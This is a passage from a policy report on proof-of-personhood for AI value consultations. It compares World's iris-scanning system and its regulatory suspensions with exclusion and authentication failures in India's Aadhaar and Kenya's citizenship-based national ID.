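Nearly everyone has an iris, except people with certain eye conditions, while more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity. A state can refuse to register a birth, deny citizenship to a minority or cancel a passport, so a consultation that accepts only government documents lets states decide who may take part. A Rohingya refugee whom no country recognises could, in principle, enrol at an Orb on the same terms as a German citizen.

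World's design also offers some protection from governments. In a document check, the organiser or the firm that runs the check holds a list of names that a court or police force might demand, but with World ID the organiser never has the names. That would matter a lot in a consultation on police use of AI, for example, where the people with the most relevant experience may be the least willing to show a passport. Enrolment is free, and World (2025) describes its purpose as serving "every human".

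This is a good argument against relying on documents alone, and the invented gates from the start of the report show how much it could be worth. In the badly placed group, only 10% held an accepted document, and the process admitted 46 people in every 1,000. If nobody needs a document and the other rates stay the same, it admits 456:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.456

But the other rates would also change. In that example, 80% of the group could reach the check because they needed only a phone or an office, whereas World's check requires an Orb. If 5% of the group live near one, the process admits about 29 people per 1,000, fewer than the document check did. World's inclusion argument depends on having enough Orbs in places where few people have papers.

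World has added two easier ways to verify, a selfie or a government ID, and each service decides which level of proof it requires. World's identity app can be downloaded in more than 150 countries, but its "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). An organiser who accepted all three levels would reach more people but could no longer be sure of counting each person only once. WorldDAO concedes in its white paper that removing duplicates across different types of credential is "hardly possible", giving the example of someone who holds both an Orb credential and one based on a phone number. That person could answer twice.

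### The regulators' orders

World launched on 24 July 2023. Nine days later, *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman’s Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme* (Meyer, 2023) reported the first national suspension. By August 2024, more than a dozen jurisdictions had suspended the project or opened investigations, according to PYMNTS's *Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Tech Faces Global Pushback*.

| Place | Date | Main objections | What followed |
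|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | August 2023 | Privacy and consent | Suspension, the first by any country |
| Spain | March 2024 | Children's data, poor information, no way to withdraw consent | Three-month ban, after which World agreed to stay out for longer |
| Portugal | 2024 | Complaints that World had scanned children | Suspension; World resumed in 2025 |
| Bavaria, for the EU | December 2024 | Storage without consent, no right to delete, weak security | Orders to delete data and obtain consent; World appealed |
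| Colombia | October 2025 | Payment for consent, unclear purposes, weak security | Permanent closure, final since June 2026 |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Payment for scans | Halt to scanning and an order to delete data |
| Spain | February 2026 | Possible breaches in a planned relaunch | Formal warning; World postponed the relaunch |

Coinlive's *Thailand Orders Sam Altman’s World Project to Halt* also mentions measures in the Philippines similar to Colombia's, and objections from regulators in Brazil, Indonesia and Hong Kong.

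These actions differ a lot in force. Colombia's order ended all of World's data processing in the country, and no further appeal is possible. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, found no violation when it issued its 2026 warning. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a regulator warn a company that its plans *could* break the rules, and the agency stresses that it doesn't need to be certain to do so (AEPD, 2026). The warning still had a considerable practical effect. Tools for Humanity had told the agency that it would open a site in Barcelona that month, but three days after the warning, the agency announced a postponement, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

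The Bavarian decision is the most detailed. Bavaria's authority took the lead because World's only EU subsidiary was there, and World has to follow the decision throughout Europe. The authority reprimanded World for keeping iris codes in plain text for almost ten months. It ordered World to delete all iris codes and code fragments collected through the European operation since the launch. It also told World to get explicit consent before storing new codes and to let users delete theirs.

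Each main order that World failed to comply with would cost it €50,000, a small sum for a project that raised $135 million in May 2025. The deadlines start only when the decision is final, and World appealed to a court in Ansbach. DL News reported in 2025 that World could keep operating during the appeal, and that the authority's president, Michael Will, expected the first hearing in about a year. By then, World had already paused scanning in Germany to overhaul its stations.

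### Paying people to enrol

World gives new users its own cryptocurrency. At one point, users received 10 tokens worth almost $9 each for an Orb scan and could claim three more every two weeks. DL News described this as a popular way to earn money in some developing countries. By mid-2025, the token's price had dropped to just under a dollar.

The payment was central to the Colombian regulator's objections. Moss's *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* (2026) reports the regulator's view that consent to the use of biometric data must be free and cannot depend on an economic incentive that affects a person's will. The regulator also found that World had not clearly explained what it would do with the data. Thailand's digital ministry, too, objected to the exchange of scans for tokens, according to Invezz's *Thailand asks Worldcoin to suspend operations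 and delete all user data* (2025). World stopped scanning there without admitting wrongdoing.

Payment played a smaller part in Bavaria, where the authority's main findings would have been the same without the tokens. The authority did think that World's conduct as a whole gave the impression that it wanted to buy people's iris codes, because it offered a reward, kept the codes permanently and gave users no way to take them back.

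Paying people for iris scans differs from paying them to take surveys, which few would call coercion. Prolific's participants sell half an hour of their time and can stop whenever they like. World's users give up iris data they can't replace, and on the Bavarian authority's reading they lost control of it once they had enrolled. An organiser using World ID could pay participants to answer questions without much legal difficulty, but the earlier payment for the scan is a problem the organiser can't control.

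Payment also affects who enrols. A sum that means little in Munich may buy a week's food elsewhere, and within the same city, people who need money are more likely than others to have a World ID. DL News found that organised groups in Berlin paid refugees and homeless people cash to have their eyes scanned, and kept the more valuable tokens. One group may have earned nearly $700,000 in two months, which implies thousands of scans at the token prices of the time.

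The Berlin scheme partly supports World's inclusion argument, because people on the margins of society did pass the check. It is much less clear whether they benefited or still control the accounts opened with their iris scans. That control matters if someone else can rent or use the accounts.

In its letter to Spain's AEPD, Tools for Humanity responded by proposing a pilot in which World users would get digital subscriptions and benefits from local or online services instead of tokens. This might calm regulators who dislike cryptocurrency, but a free subscription is also an economic incentive, so Colombia's objection would still seem to apply.

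### Children

Complaints that World had scanned minors led Spain and Portugal to act in 2024. World requires users to be at least 18, but when the Bavarian authority examined the app, users only had to confirm their age themselves. The authority left the protection of minors to separate proceedings.

Age is hard to verify without documents, and an iris code contains no date of birth. World could require a passport or identity card, but that would exclude adults who have neither. It could estimate age from the face, but such estimates are least useful for people close to 18, and errors would exclude some young adults. An AI consultation restricted to adults would face the same choice, unless its organizers trusted participants to report their own age.

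### Erasure against uniqueness

To recognise someone who tries to enrol twice, World must keep data derived from their first scan for as long as the uniqueness check is to work. The GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data deleted when, for example, they withdraw consent. If World deletes an iris code, the same person can enrol again as a newcomer and receive a new World ID. The new private key produces new nullifiers, so every service will treat its owner as a different person.

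World's consent form split the use of iris codes into two parts. Users consented to the first comparison of their code with the existing ones. For keeping the code and comparing later users' codes with it, World relied on its "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud, a legal basis that does not require consent. The Bavarian authority rejected this legal basis. Because users had consented only to the first comparison, they could withdraw their consent only between ticking a box in the app and finishing at the Orb, a period of a few minutes to a few days.

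World argued that the codes were not legally biometric data, because it used them only to sort people into new and existing users, never to find out who anyone was. The authority replied that sorting people by eye colour would be categorisation, because the category can be read directly from the eye. But World has to compare a person's iris with everyone else's to learn whether that person is already a user, and that is identification even if nobody knows the person's name.

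Under the Bavarian regulator's reading, European law puts a biometric uniqueness check under the same strict rules as a system that identifies people by name from their faces, even if the check collects no names. A consultation that chose such a check because it seemed less intrusive would therefore face those rules too.

World also warned that making storage depend on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system. The authority replied that people who stay enrolled can't enrol again, because their codes are still stored, and that people who delete their codes lose their World ID, so they would have only one at a time even if they returned. It said that before deleting a code, World could ask connected services whether they had blocked the person for bad behaviour, and keep the code only if one had. The authority thought temporary storage would be enough to stop people collecting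 the sign-up payment repeatedly.

However, limiting each person to one World ID at a time does not fully prevent repeat answers to a consultation. Someone could answer, delete their code, enrol again and answer a second time before the consultation closed. The organiser could prevent this by accepting only people who enrolled before the opening day, but that would also exclude honest people who enrolled later. Or World could delay deletion until the consultation closed, if participants had explicitly agreed.

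A right to erasure weakens the uniqueness check, but the danger for value input is probably small because each extra answer requires a deletion and another trip to an Orb. An attacker who wanted 81 fake responses, the number that moved a result from 60% to 63% in the earlier example, would have to make 81 trips or recruit people to make them. World's case is stronger for services that want to ban someone permanently.

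For about five weeks in spring 2024, World let users delete their codes. It withdrew the option when it introduced the split storage, arguing that the pieces were not personal data and that it had no duty to delete them. That argument has become World's main defence. In its January 2026 letter to the AEPD, Tools for Humanity wrote that its newer method makes the data anonymous once it leaves the Orb, and that users now hold their own biometric data on their phones.

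Regulators disagree about whether splitting can make data anonymous. Will told DL News that it could, as long as nobody has all the pieces and World can guarantee that nobody will. Moss reports that Colombia's regulator took the opposite view. It accepted encryption and fragmentation as legitimate safeguards, but said the information isn't anonymous if the system can still single out an individual. The AEPD suspected that the code was still biometric data. It also doubted that users fully controlled the data on their phones, because they could reach it only through Tools for Humanity's app.

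The Colombian position seems better, at least for someone who regrets enrolling. If the pieces are legally anonymous, the right to erasure no longer applies to them, yet an Orb would still recognise that person years later, because the uniqueness check depends on it. Splitting protects people if a database is stolen, but it doesn't help someone who wants their data erased.

Some of the conflict arises because World wants to run one permanent register for every purpose. An organiser could in theory scan participants for a single consultation and delete all the codes when it ended. But everyone would then need a new scan for the next consultation, which would probably be too expensive for a survey about chatbots.

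### The people outside

A closure such as Colombia's excludes a whole country, whatever documents or views its residents have. Regulators close these operations to protect people, and Colombia's had serious reasons. But a consultation that admitted only people with a World ID would exclude Bogotá residents who did nothing to cause the dispute and had not already enrolled.

Distance from an Orb excludes other people, and World plans to expand where its customers are. In April 2026 its chief product officer told Axios that most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles would soon be within five to ten minutes of an Orb. World has also offered to put Orbs inside the offices of companies that use its credential for Zoom meetings (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next*). These are sensible places to look for paying clients, but people without papers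 mostly live elsewhere. A service that brings an Orb to the user on request might help, and World piloted one in Argentina before planning to offer it in San Francisco.

Users may also have to return to an Orb to renew their credential because, according to World's white paper, improved software can make old iris codes obsolete. The developers hoped to let phones do this with stored images instead. Until they can, a person who traveled to the city to enroll may later drop out if they can't make the trip again.

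World can also reject a newcomer by mistakenly matching their iris code to someone else's. The Bavarian authority pointed out that a wrong rejection could lock a person out of every service that requires a World ID. At the invented error rate of one in 100 million used earlier, a newcomer to a register of 17.9 million would have a 16% chance of a false match. At one in a trillion, the chance would be about one in 56,000. Iris codes are far more reliable than most biometrics, so World's true rate may well be closer to one in a trillion. In a national ID system, an operator can resolve a false match by comparing the two people's names and papers. World deliberately collects neither, so a person it wrongly rejects can't clear up the mistake that way.

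Some people will refuse the scan because an iris can't be changed like a password. According to PYMNTS, Will told *The Wall Street Journal* that once someone has a picture of your iris, you can never be anonymous again. People who refuse for such reasons would probably answer a survey about AI differently from everyone else, because distrust of technology companies could both keep them away from the Orb and shape their answers.

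Altman's role in World would also keep some of the public's sharpest critics of AI companies out of the results. Before telling OpenAI how its models should behave, a person who distrusts the company would have to give a scan of their eyes to a project its chief executive co-founded. World is a separate organisation, and the cryptography would hide the person's name from OpenAI, but few people are likely to read the white paper before deciding whether to be scanned.

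### A suspension halfway through

If a regulator orders World to stop when a consultation that requires World ID has been open for a month, the effect on the consultation depends on the order.

If the order stops only new scans, people who already have a World ID can probably still take part. Their private keys are on their phones and the list of public keys is on a blockchain, so they don't need an Orb to participate. When World paused scanning in Germany in 2025, its app stayed available. Nobody else in the country could join, however. The consultation would continue with only those who enrolled early, including many cryptocurrency enthusiasts and people who wanted the payment.

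An order to delete the data is more disruptive. If World deletes the iris codes but leaves the public keys on the list, the old credentials may still work technically, and their owners could cross a border, enrol again and take part twice. If World also cancels the credentials, genuine participants lose their place. That looks more likely for people still living in Colombia, because World is no longer allowed to process personal data there and receives an IP address whenever someone uses a World ID. The organiser could choose between less certainty about duplicates and fewer Colombian participants, but could not control the regulator's timetable.

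The damage might not show in the overall result. Colombians made up roughly 11% of World's users. If they were also 11% of a consultation's expected participants, and half had answered before the closure, their share of the final answers would drop to about 6%. If their support for a rule differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the overall figure would move by only about one point, even though half the expected Colombian participants would be missing.

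The organiser could give the remaining Colombian answers more weight, but only after asking participants where they live, since the credential doesn't show it. An organiser who left out that question to protect privacy could not tell how many Colombians were missing.

Organisers could prepare for a suspension by offering a second way to take part from the start, such as an invitation from a trusted local group. Some people could then answer twice, but that seems acceptable for most consultations on AI, because a few duplicates do less harm than losing all the respondents from a country. Organisers can also limit how many invitations each group hands out.

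## India's Aadhaar: exclusion inside a near-universal biometric system

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, has about 1.34 billion living holders, according to the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). That is some 75 times the roughly 18 million people World had signed up by April 2026. Indians use Aadhaar to claim welfare, open bank accounts and buy SIM cards rather than to give opinions on AI. But it reaches nearly every adult in a very large and unequal country, so it is a good test of whether exclusion disappears once almost everyone is enrolled.

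### Enrolling once and proving it again

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to residents. Anyone who has spent at least 182 days of the past 12 months in India may apply, according to UIDAI's *Aadhaar Handbook* (2026), so the number is evidence of residence, not citizenship.

At an enrolment centre, an operator records the applicant's name, date of birth, gender and address, takes a photograph, and scans their fingerprints and irises. UIDAI then checks that the person has not already enrolled. UIDAI (2012) reported that the system missed only 0.035% of duplicates and that 0.14% of people had fingerprints and irises too poor for it to use. Staff checked those people manually, and the policy was to give every genuine resident a number regardless of the quality of their fingerprints and irises.

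UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* reports that the check also wrongly matched 0.057% of newcomers to someone else when the register held 84 million people. If each comparison were still as accurate, the formula given earlier would give a rate of about 0.9%, or one newcomer in 110, for a register of 1.34 billion. UIDAI has probably improved the technology since.

Authentication is a separate step that happens every time someone uses the number. A ration shop, for instance, sends UIDAI the customer's Aadhaar number and a fresh fingerprint. UIDAI compares the print with the one on file under that number and replies yes or no. It can also check an iris, a face, personal details, or a one-time code sent to the holder's phone. Because the comparison is one-to-one, the usual mistake is a false rejection.

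A person can therefore pass the uniqueness check at 30 and fail authentication at 60. In *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards*, a 2025 reply to Parliament, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology attributed many fingerprint problems to old age and manual labour, which wear down the ridges. Enrolment figures don't include these failures, because the people affected are already enrolled.

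### What a small failure rate comes to

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018) gives the share of biometric authentications that produced a match. The share was lowest in 2015, at 90.9%, and highest in 2014, at 95.0%. In the first three months of 2018, it was 93.5%. A 2012 trial had found accuracy of 98% for fingerprints and 99% for irises, so authentication worked noticeably less well in everyday use than in the trial.

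India has 205 million ration cards, which entitle about 800 million people to subsidised food, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. Suppose one member of each household has to scan a finger once a month, and 6.5% of scans don't match, as in early 2018:

205 million × 0.065 ≈ 13.3 million

More than 13 million scans would fail every month. The ministry objects to calling these failures because the system also returns a "no" when someone tries to use another person's number, places a finger badly or types the number wrong. The first is a correct rejection, but the other two are false rejections.

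The failure rate may also be higher for government services, where it matters most. According to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*, UIDAI's chief executive told India's Supreme Court that authentication for these services failed 12% of the time, and that UIDAI counts several tries on the same day as a success if one of them works.

Most people succeed eventually. Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues (2019), in *State of Aadhaar*, asked Indians about their most recent biometric authentication. The first attempt had failed for 27%, and people needed 1.4 attempts on average. Yet 16% said that their fingerprints didn't go through at all. If each attempt independently had a 27% chance of failing, only about 2% of people would still be failing after three. The two survey answers may not cover exactly the same occasions, but the gap between 16% and 2% is large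 enough to suggest that failures fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with worn fingerprints.

On their last visit, 5% of ration users failed authentication, and 1.5% failed and received no food. Applied to 205 million ration cards, the 1.5% rate gives about three million households a month. In total, 22% of ration users had gone without rations on their last attempt for any reason, so failed scans were a small part of a larger problem with the shops.

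The alternatives to a fingerprint did not help everyone. Only 39% of adult holders had a correct mobile number linked to their Aadhaar, so the rest could not receive a one-time code. About two-thirds of the people whose fingerprints failed for rations or a pension could not authenticate any other way. Two-thirds of the ration users whose fingerprints failed still got their food, so some shopkeepers must have handed it over without authentication, perhaps because they knew the customer.

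The government doesn't seem to know how many genuine people the scans turn away now. India's national auditor, the CAG, found that UIDAI had no system for analysing why authentications fail. In 2025 an MP asked whether anyone had surveyed how often genuine beneficiaries lose benefits because of a failed scan, and the ministry's reply didn't cite a survey. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that, the month before, members of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that failures could shut eligible people out of welfare.

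### Who had no number

*State of Aadhaar* remains the fullest account of the people outside the system, though it is now seven years old. Dalberg, a consulting firm, wrote it with funding from Omidyar Network India, an investment firm. Between May and September 2019, interviewers gave a ten-minute survey to 147,868 people in 28 states and territories and a 45-minute survey to another 19,209. Household surveys tend to miss homeless people, so the researchers sought out extra homeless respondents. They also sought out extra third-gender respondents, a category in Indian law that includes many transgender people.

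About 8% of the population, some 102 million people, had no Aadhaar, but 75 million of them were children. Among adults the figure was 3%. Three-quarters of those adults lived in two north-eastern states, Assam and Meghalaya, where 90% and 61% of residents were not enrolled. Officials had held back enrolment there because of disputes over who was living in India legally, a problem that better scanners would not have solved. In August 2019, a new list of citizens in Assam left off nearly two million people, according to The Express Tribune's *India's biometric ID excludes homeless, transgender people*.

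In the rest of the country the gaps were small and concentrated. About 30% of homeless people and 27% of third-gender people lacked a number, roughly ten and nine times the rate for all adults. More than four in five of the unenrolled people in these two groups wanted an Aadhaar but had been unable to get one. One of them, a 40-year-old trans woman in Bangalore whom the researchers call Ankita, tried four times in four years. When she went to an enrolment centre with a group of others, staff told them, "We don't give it to you people," and refused to let them in.

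Among people without Aadhaar, 15% said that an Aadhaar problem had shut them out of food rations, public works jobs or a pension. Among homeless people, 40% of those with Aadhaar had a ration card, compared with 10% of those without. Some of that difference must come from other disadvantages, since two-thirds of the homeless people without Aadhaar had no other ID either. Across all respondents, 2.5% blamed Aadhaar for keeping them out of one of these three programmes, and about a third of this group had previously received the benefit. Other causes, such as a local office that never processed the application, had excluded 22% of all respondents.

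Aadhaar also gave 8% of respondents, and 15% of homeless people, their first ID. Many of them used it to open a bank account or buy a SIM card for the first time. Overall, 92% of respondents were satisfied with Aadhaar, but 67% of the people it had kept out of a service were satisfied too, so satisfaction is a poor way to detect exclusion. Prashant, a driver in Bangalore, missed two months of rations because of a delay in linking his number, but didn't think it was worth complaining about.

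Leaving out 3% of adults would barely change a national average. But a consultation that relied on Aadhaar would miss nearly a third of homeless people, and in 2019 it would have been almost useless in Assam.

### The government's case

The government defends Aadhaar by pointing to its wide coverage and its role in reducing fraud. More than 3,100 benefit schemes now use Aadhaar, and the Press Information Bureau describes the results as "targeted, transparent, and leak-proof". Before Aadhaar, one person could hold several ration cards under different names, and a dealer could collect grain for customers who had died or never existed. A uniqueness check is a sensible response to such fraud. PRS Legislative Research reports that officials removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025, and that 99.3% of people entitled to rations now have an Aadhaar number linked to their card.

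The law also bars agencies from denying an eligible person a benefit because they have no Aadhaar or can't authenticate, and requires agencies to offer them another way to identify themselves. Under guidelines from 2017, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Error Rate of Aadhaar Biometric Authentication* (2018) summarises, agencies should try iris scanners or one-time codes. If no online method works, they may give the benefit to anyone who possesses an Aadhaar and record the transaction in a register.

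These are good rules, but the survey shows that they often weren't applied at the shop counter in 2019. The parliamentary committee whose report PRS summarised was still hearing of failed scans among elderly people and labourers in July 2026. The total number of cancelled cards doesn't separate fakes from the cards of households that moved, died out or had a card cancelled by mistake. The committee's list of 29 million suspect cases has a similar problem. Most are ration cards that nobody has used for some time, and a card can go unused because its owner never existed or because its owner stopped coming when the scan never worked.

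### The experiment in Jharkhand

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied Jharkhand, a poor eastern state of more than 30 million people, as it began requiring a fingerprint scan before a household could collect its grain. A lottery decided which areas switched first, and the economists compared them with areas that had not yet switched. To measure both the harm and the benefit, they looked at what households received and at leakage, meaning grain that the government sends out but eligible households never get.

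The first stage, which relied on scans alone, did not measurably reduce leakage. A scan can confirm that the right customer is in the shop, but not how much grain the dealer hands over. A dealer can still record five kilograms and hand over four. The households least prepared for the change, those that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, lost part of their benefit, and some lost all of it.

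The state then began what the researchers call reconciliation. It used the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have, and cut deliveries by that amount. Leakage fell, but some of the cut came out of the rations of genuine households.

An invented example shows why. A shop receives 1,000 kilograms of grain a month, and its machine records 900 handed out. The dealer should keep the other 100 in stock but sells it. After ten months, the records show 1,000 kilograms in stock, but the storeroom is empty. Because the shop appears to have a full month's supply, the state sends nothing. The government has stopped paying for stolen grain, but customers who passed every scan get no grain that month.

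Over the whole reform, corruption fell and between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point. The evidence is stronger for the introduction of scanning, which the lottery covered, than for reconciliation. There the economists relied on a natural experiment, which leaves more room for other causes.

The distinction led to a public dispute. Drèze and colleagues, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, objected that newspaper articles and other summaries by Muralidharan and colleagues gave the impression of experimental evidence that fingerprint scanning had reduced leakage, when no such evidence existed. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their reading. The critics are right on this narrow point. The savings in Jharkhand came from using the records to cut deliveries, so they don't prove that identity checks stop fraud.

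The check also targeted the wrong people, because it tested customers when dealers did much of the stealing. An AI consultation can make a similar mistake if it verifies every participant but does nothing to stop the organiser from ignoring their answers.

### The introducers

Aadhaar makes an exception for people without papers, who can enrol through an introducer. According to UIDAI's *Understanding Aadhaar Enrolment and Update* (2019), an introducer may vouch only for people they know, and confirms each person with the introducer's own Aadhaar number and fingerprint.

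Hardly anyone obtained an Aadhaar number through an introducer. The Wire's *Most Aadhar Cards Issued to Those Who Already Have IDs* reports UIDAI's answer to a request under India's freedom of information law. Of the first 835 million numbers issued, 219,000 (0.03%) had gone to people who used an introducer. UIDAI couldn't say how many had applied that way, so the number it turned down is unknown.

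The two people who made the request concluded that if many Indians had no ID, UIDAI's Aadhaar project was doing little for them, and if few lacked ID, the project had lost its main justification, which was that poor people couldn't prove who they were.

There is decent evidence that the introducer route was hard to access. In early 2014, state governments had appointed about 3,700 introducers, or roughly one for every 340,000 people in the country, according to a ministerial reply reported by Business Standard. By then, UIDAI had issued 576 million numbers, and introducers had introduced about 210,000 people. Based on the later count, they accounted for only about 9,000 of the next 259 million enrolments. The figures are rounded, but they show that almost no one was still enrolling this way. The requirement that introducers know the applicant would have made the route even harder to use for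 someone sleeping at a railway station far from home.

Many people without papers also seem to have enrolled without an introducer. A reply held by the Parliament of India lists public scrutiny of the national population register as a third way to enrol. An official question-and-answer sheet reproduced by TaxGuru explains that relatives could also enrol on a family document if the head of the family vouched for them. The Wire's conclusion that the 99.97% who didn't use an introducer already had two identity documents therefore doesn't follow. In *State of Aadhaar*, 8% of people said that Aadhaar was their first ID, more than 250 times the share who used an introducer. Nearly all of them must have enrolled by one of these other routes, or with a paper they didn't think of as an ID.

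Both readings are probably right about different people. A wife or grandmother without papers usually had a relative who could get her enrolled. The shortage of introducers harmed people who had neither papers nor such a relative. Among adults who wanted Aadhaar but hadn't applied, 37% said the local centre was closed or didn't exist, 21% didn't know where to go and 9% lacked the documents. UIDAI had created introducers for that last group, who by 2019 evidently hadn't heard of them or couldn't find one.

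Low use is therefore a bad reason to scrap an exception route. An organiser who offers vouching in an AI consultation would need to record how many people ask for it and how many are refused, which UIDAI did not do.

### From the ration shop to the survey

People make repeated attempts to get an Aadhaar and to use it. Those who tried and failed to enrol had made an average of 2.3 round trips. If a fingerprint scan fails at a ration shop, someone whose household may depend on the grain for more than half its monthly food will wipe their finger and try again, or come back the next day. Someone answering questions about how a chatbot should behave has no such reason to persist and will probably close the page.

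Aadhaar's final failure rates are therefore too optimistic a guide for AI value input. The first attempt failed for 27% of people in the 2019 survey, but only 5% of ration users ended their last visit without a match. If people giving value input gave up after one failure, an organiser with the same equipment would lose closer to 27% of them. A selfie check on a modern phone may well fail less often than an old fingerprint reader in a village shop. UIDAI now promotes face authentication for elderly people and labourers. But face checks exclude some disabled people, and in 2025 India's Supreme Court ordered that digital identity checks be made accessible to them.

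The problem of repeated checks applies more directly to AI value input. Prolific asks its panel members for new selfie videos from time to time, and a deliberation might check faces at the start of every session. Suppose 6.5% of participants fail the check at each of four sessions and don't return. If the failures are random, about a quarter of participants are lost by the end (0.935⁴ ≈ 0.76). If the same people would fail every time, the loss stays at 6.5%, but almost all of those lost are people whose faces the camera handles badly.

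The ration shop has some protections that an online survey lacks. A dealer who has known a customer for years can ignore a failed biometric check, and the customer has a legal right to the rations. Software that has rejected a selfie usually can't make an exception, and people have no legal right to take part in a company's consultation. People shut out of a survey are also unlikely to protest, because they may never think about it again, whereas a family that loses its rations knows what it has lost. The organiser won't find out about them unless the system logs failed attempts and someone follows them up.

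## Kenya's national ID: stateless people and citizens without papers

Unlike India, which gives Aadhaar numbers to residents without asking whether they are citizens, Kenya issues its national identity card only to citizens, so applicants have to prove their nationality as well as their identity. Even applicants in Kenya with perfect fingerprints can fail to get a card because they lack an earlier document or because an official doubts the ones they have. Any digital ID that Kenya builds on the card leaves out the same people.

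### A chain of documents

Kenyans must apply for a national ID card when they turn 18. The law requires evidence of birth in Kenya, such as a birth certificate or baptismal card, and a parent's Kenyan ID or passport as evidence of citizenship, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *How Ruto Abolishing Secondary ID Vetting Will Affect Kenyans*. With the card, Kenyans can get a passport, a driving licence, a bank account and a SIM card. Officials at each step rely on the document from the step before, so one missing document blocks every later step.

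Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 16 Kenyan Somalis who had applied for the card at 18 and been refused. All said they couldn't buy a SIM card, which people in Kenya need for mobile money services such as M-Pesa. One man finished a technology course at a Nairobi college but never formally graduated, because he had to show a national ID to rent the gown.

Parents can pass the problem on to their children, because registering a birth also requires an ID. A 28-year-old man without one had his brother register both of his children as the brother's own. Their birth certificates name their uncle as their father, so when they turn 18 they will presumably have to present his ID as a parent's and hope that nobody investigates.

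### Extra vetting

Officials added steps to getting an ID for some groups. Between 1963 and 1967, ethnic Somalis in northern Kenya fought to join Somalia. The government then introduced extra checks to tell its own Somali citizens from people across the border, and kept these checks for about 60 years. According to Kujenga Amani (2025), a publication on peacebuilding in Africa, young applicants had to produce their grandparents' identity documents and go before a committee of local administrators, security officers and village elders.

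Requiring a grandparent's papers as well as a parent's can exclude many people. If 90% of applicants can produce a parent's card, but only half of those can also produce a grandparent's, the pass rate falls from 90% to 45%. The extra requirement applies in a herding region where the state registered few people in the past.

Nubians, a mostly Muslim minority descended from Sudanese soldiers who served in the British colonial army, have faced similar demands. In *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the Forum complained to the High Court of Kenya that the law let registration officers ask people from marginalised areas for additional evidence. The Forum also said that two African human rights bodies had already found that Kenya's registration practices infringed Nubians' rights.

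The government had reason to worry about security. Al-Shabaab, an armed group based in Somalia, attacked the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi in 2013 and Garissa University in 2015, and a Kenyan ID would help an infiltrator move around. But Kujenga Amani reports that the vetting was often corrupt and slow. A committee that takes bribes offers little protection against an armed group with money, and it does the most harm to honest applicants who can't afford to pay.

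### Citizens on the refugee list

Tens of thousands of Kenyan Somalis faced a different obstacle. During the droughts after the Dadaab refugee camps opened in 1991, families who had lost their livestock registered there as refugees to get food and medical care. Some stayed for years, but four of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed stayed for a few days at most, and two were under three years old when a relative took them there.

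From 2007, registration in the refugee camps included fingerprints. Kenya now checks the fingerprints of everyone who applies for a national ID against the refugee database, which it took over from the UN refugee agency in 2016. If it finds a match, it refuses the card. Human Rights Watch estimated that about 40,000 Kenyans were affected.

The biometric errors discussed so far were false rejections and false matches. Here the match is correct, because the applicant is the person who gave those fingerprints in Dadaab, but the record wrongly lists a citizen as a foreigner. More accurate scanners would not prevent these refusals, since they would match applicants to the incorrect records more reliably.

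*Stateless at Home* (Okata, 2026) describes Amina Saida, whose parents took her to Dadaab when she was two. When she applied for an ID in 2022, she presented her parents' Kenyan identity cards, but the registrar told her she was from Somalia. She was still waiting for an ID in April 2026.

Getting off the list takes many of the same papers as getting an ID. Applicants must appear in person with their parents and bring proof of age and a written introduction from their local chief (a government administrator), according to The Standard's *Government commence process to de-register Kenyans from UNHCR*. Some applicants said the vetting committees also asked for their grandparents' identity cards.

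In 2021 three of those affected and a rights group in Garissa, Haki na Sheria, took the government to court. One of them, Sahal Abdi Amin, was eight when his uncle registered him as a refugee at a camp. He had since trained as a teacher, and in August 2020 a vetting committee had cleared him as a Kenyan, but his name was still in the refugee database. The government replied that the petitioners had caused their own misfortune by registering falsely, which is a crime.

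In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), Judge John Onyiego of the High Court of Kenya ruled mostly for the petitioners. He accepted that people had lied about being refugees, but found that they did so out of hunger and that nobody loses citizenship by birth for such a lie. He gave the government 60 days to remove everyone the committees had already cleared from the refugee database. He refused to declare the others citizens, because the committees had not yet examined them, but ordered the government to restart the vetting within six months.

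In late 2021 the petitioners told the court that committees had cleared 14,762 people in Garissa county and more than 4,500 in neighbouring Wajir. In April 2026, Kenya's refugee commissioner told Okata that the government had cleared at least 14,000 people and had 26,000 left. She said the work was slow because intelligence officers had to take part to prevent fraud. Her figure may leave out Wajir, but either way the total seems to have barely moved in more than four years.

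People who are cleared may still not get a card. Adan Gure, who had registered hoping to join his wife abroad, went through vetting in 2020. Officials told him his ID would be ready within three months, but he still had none in 2026, more than a year after the court's deadline.

Even having an ID may not be enough. The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, reports on Adan Abdi Gase, a 66-year-old from Garissa who had an ID card. Officials assured him in 2019 that he wasn't in the refugee system, but a year later, when he needed a birth certificate to apply for a passport, he found out that he was. He said the card was useful only at police checkpoints.

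### Huduma Namba and Maisha Namba

While these cases dragged on, Kenya was trying to move its identity system online. A law that took effect in January 2019 created a central population register, and the government began giving everyone in it a single number, the Huduma Namba. The register was to cover citizens and registered foreigners and be the single source all public services checked.

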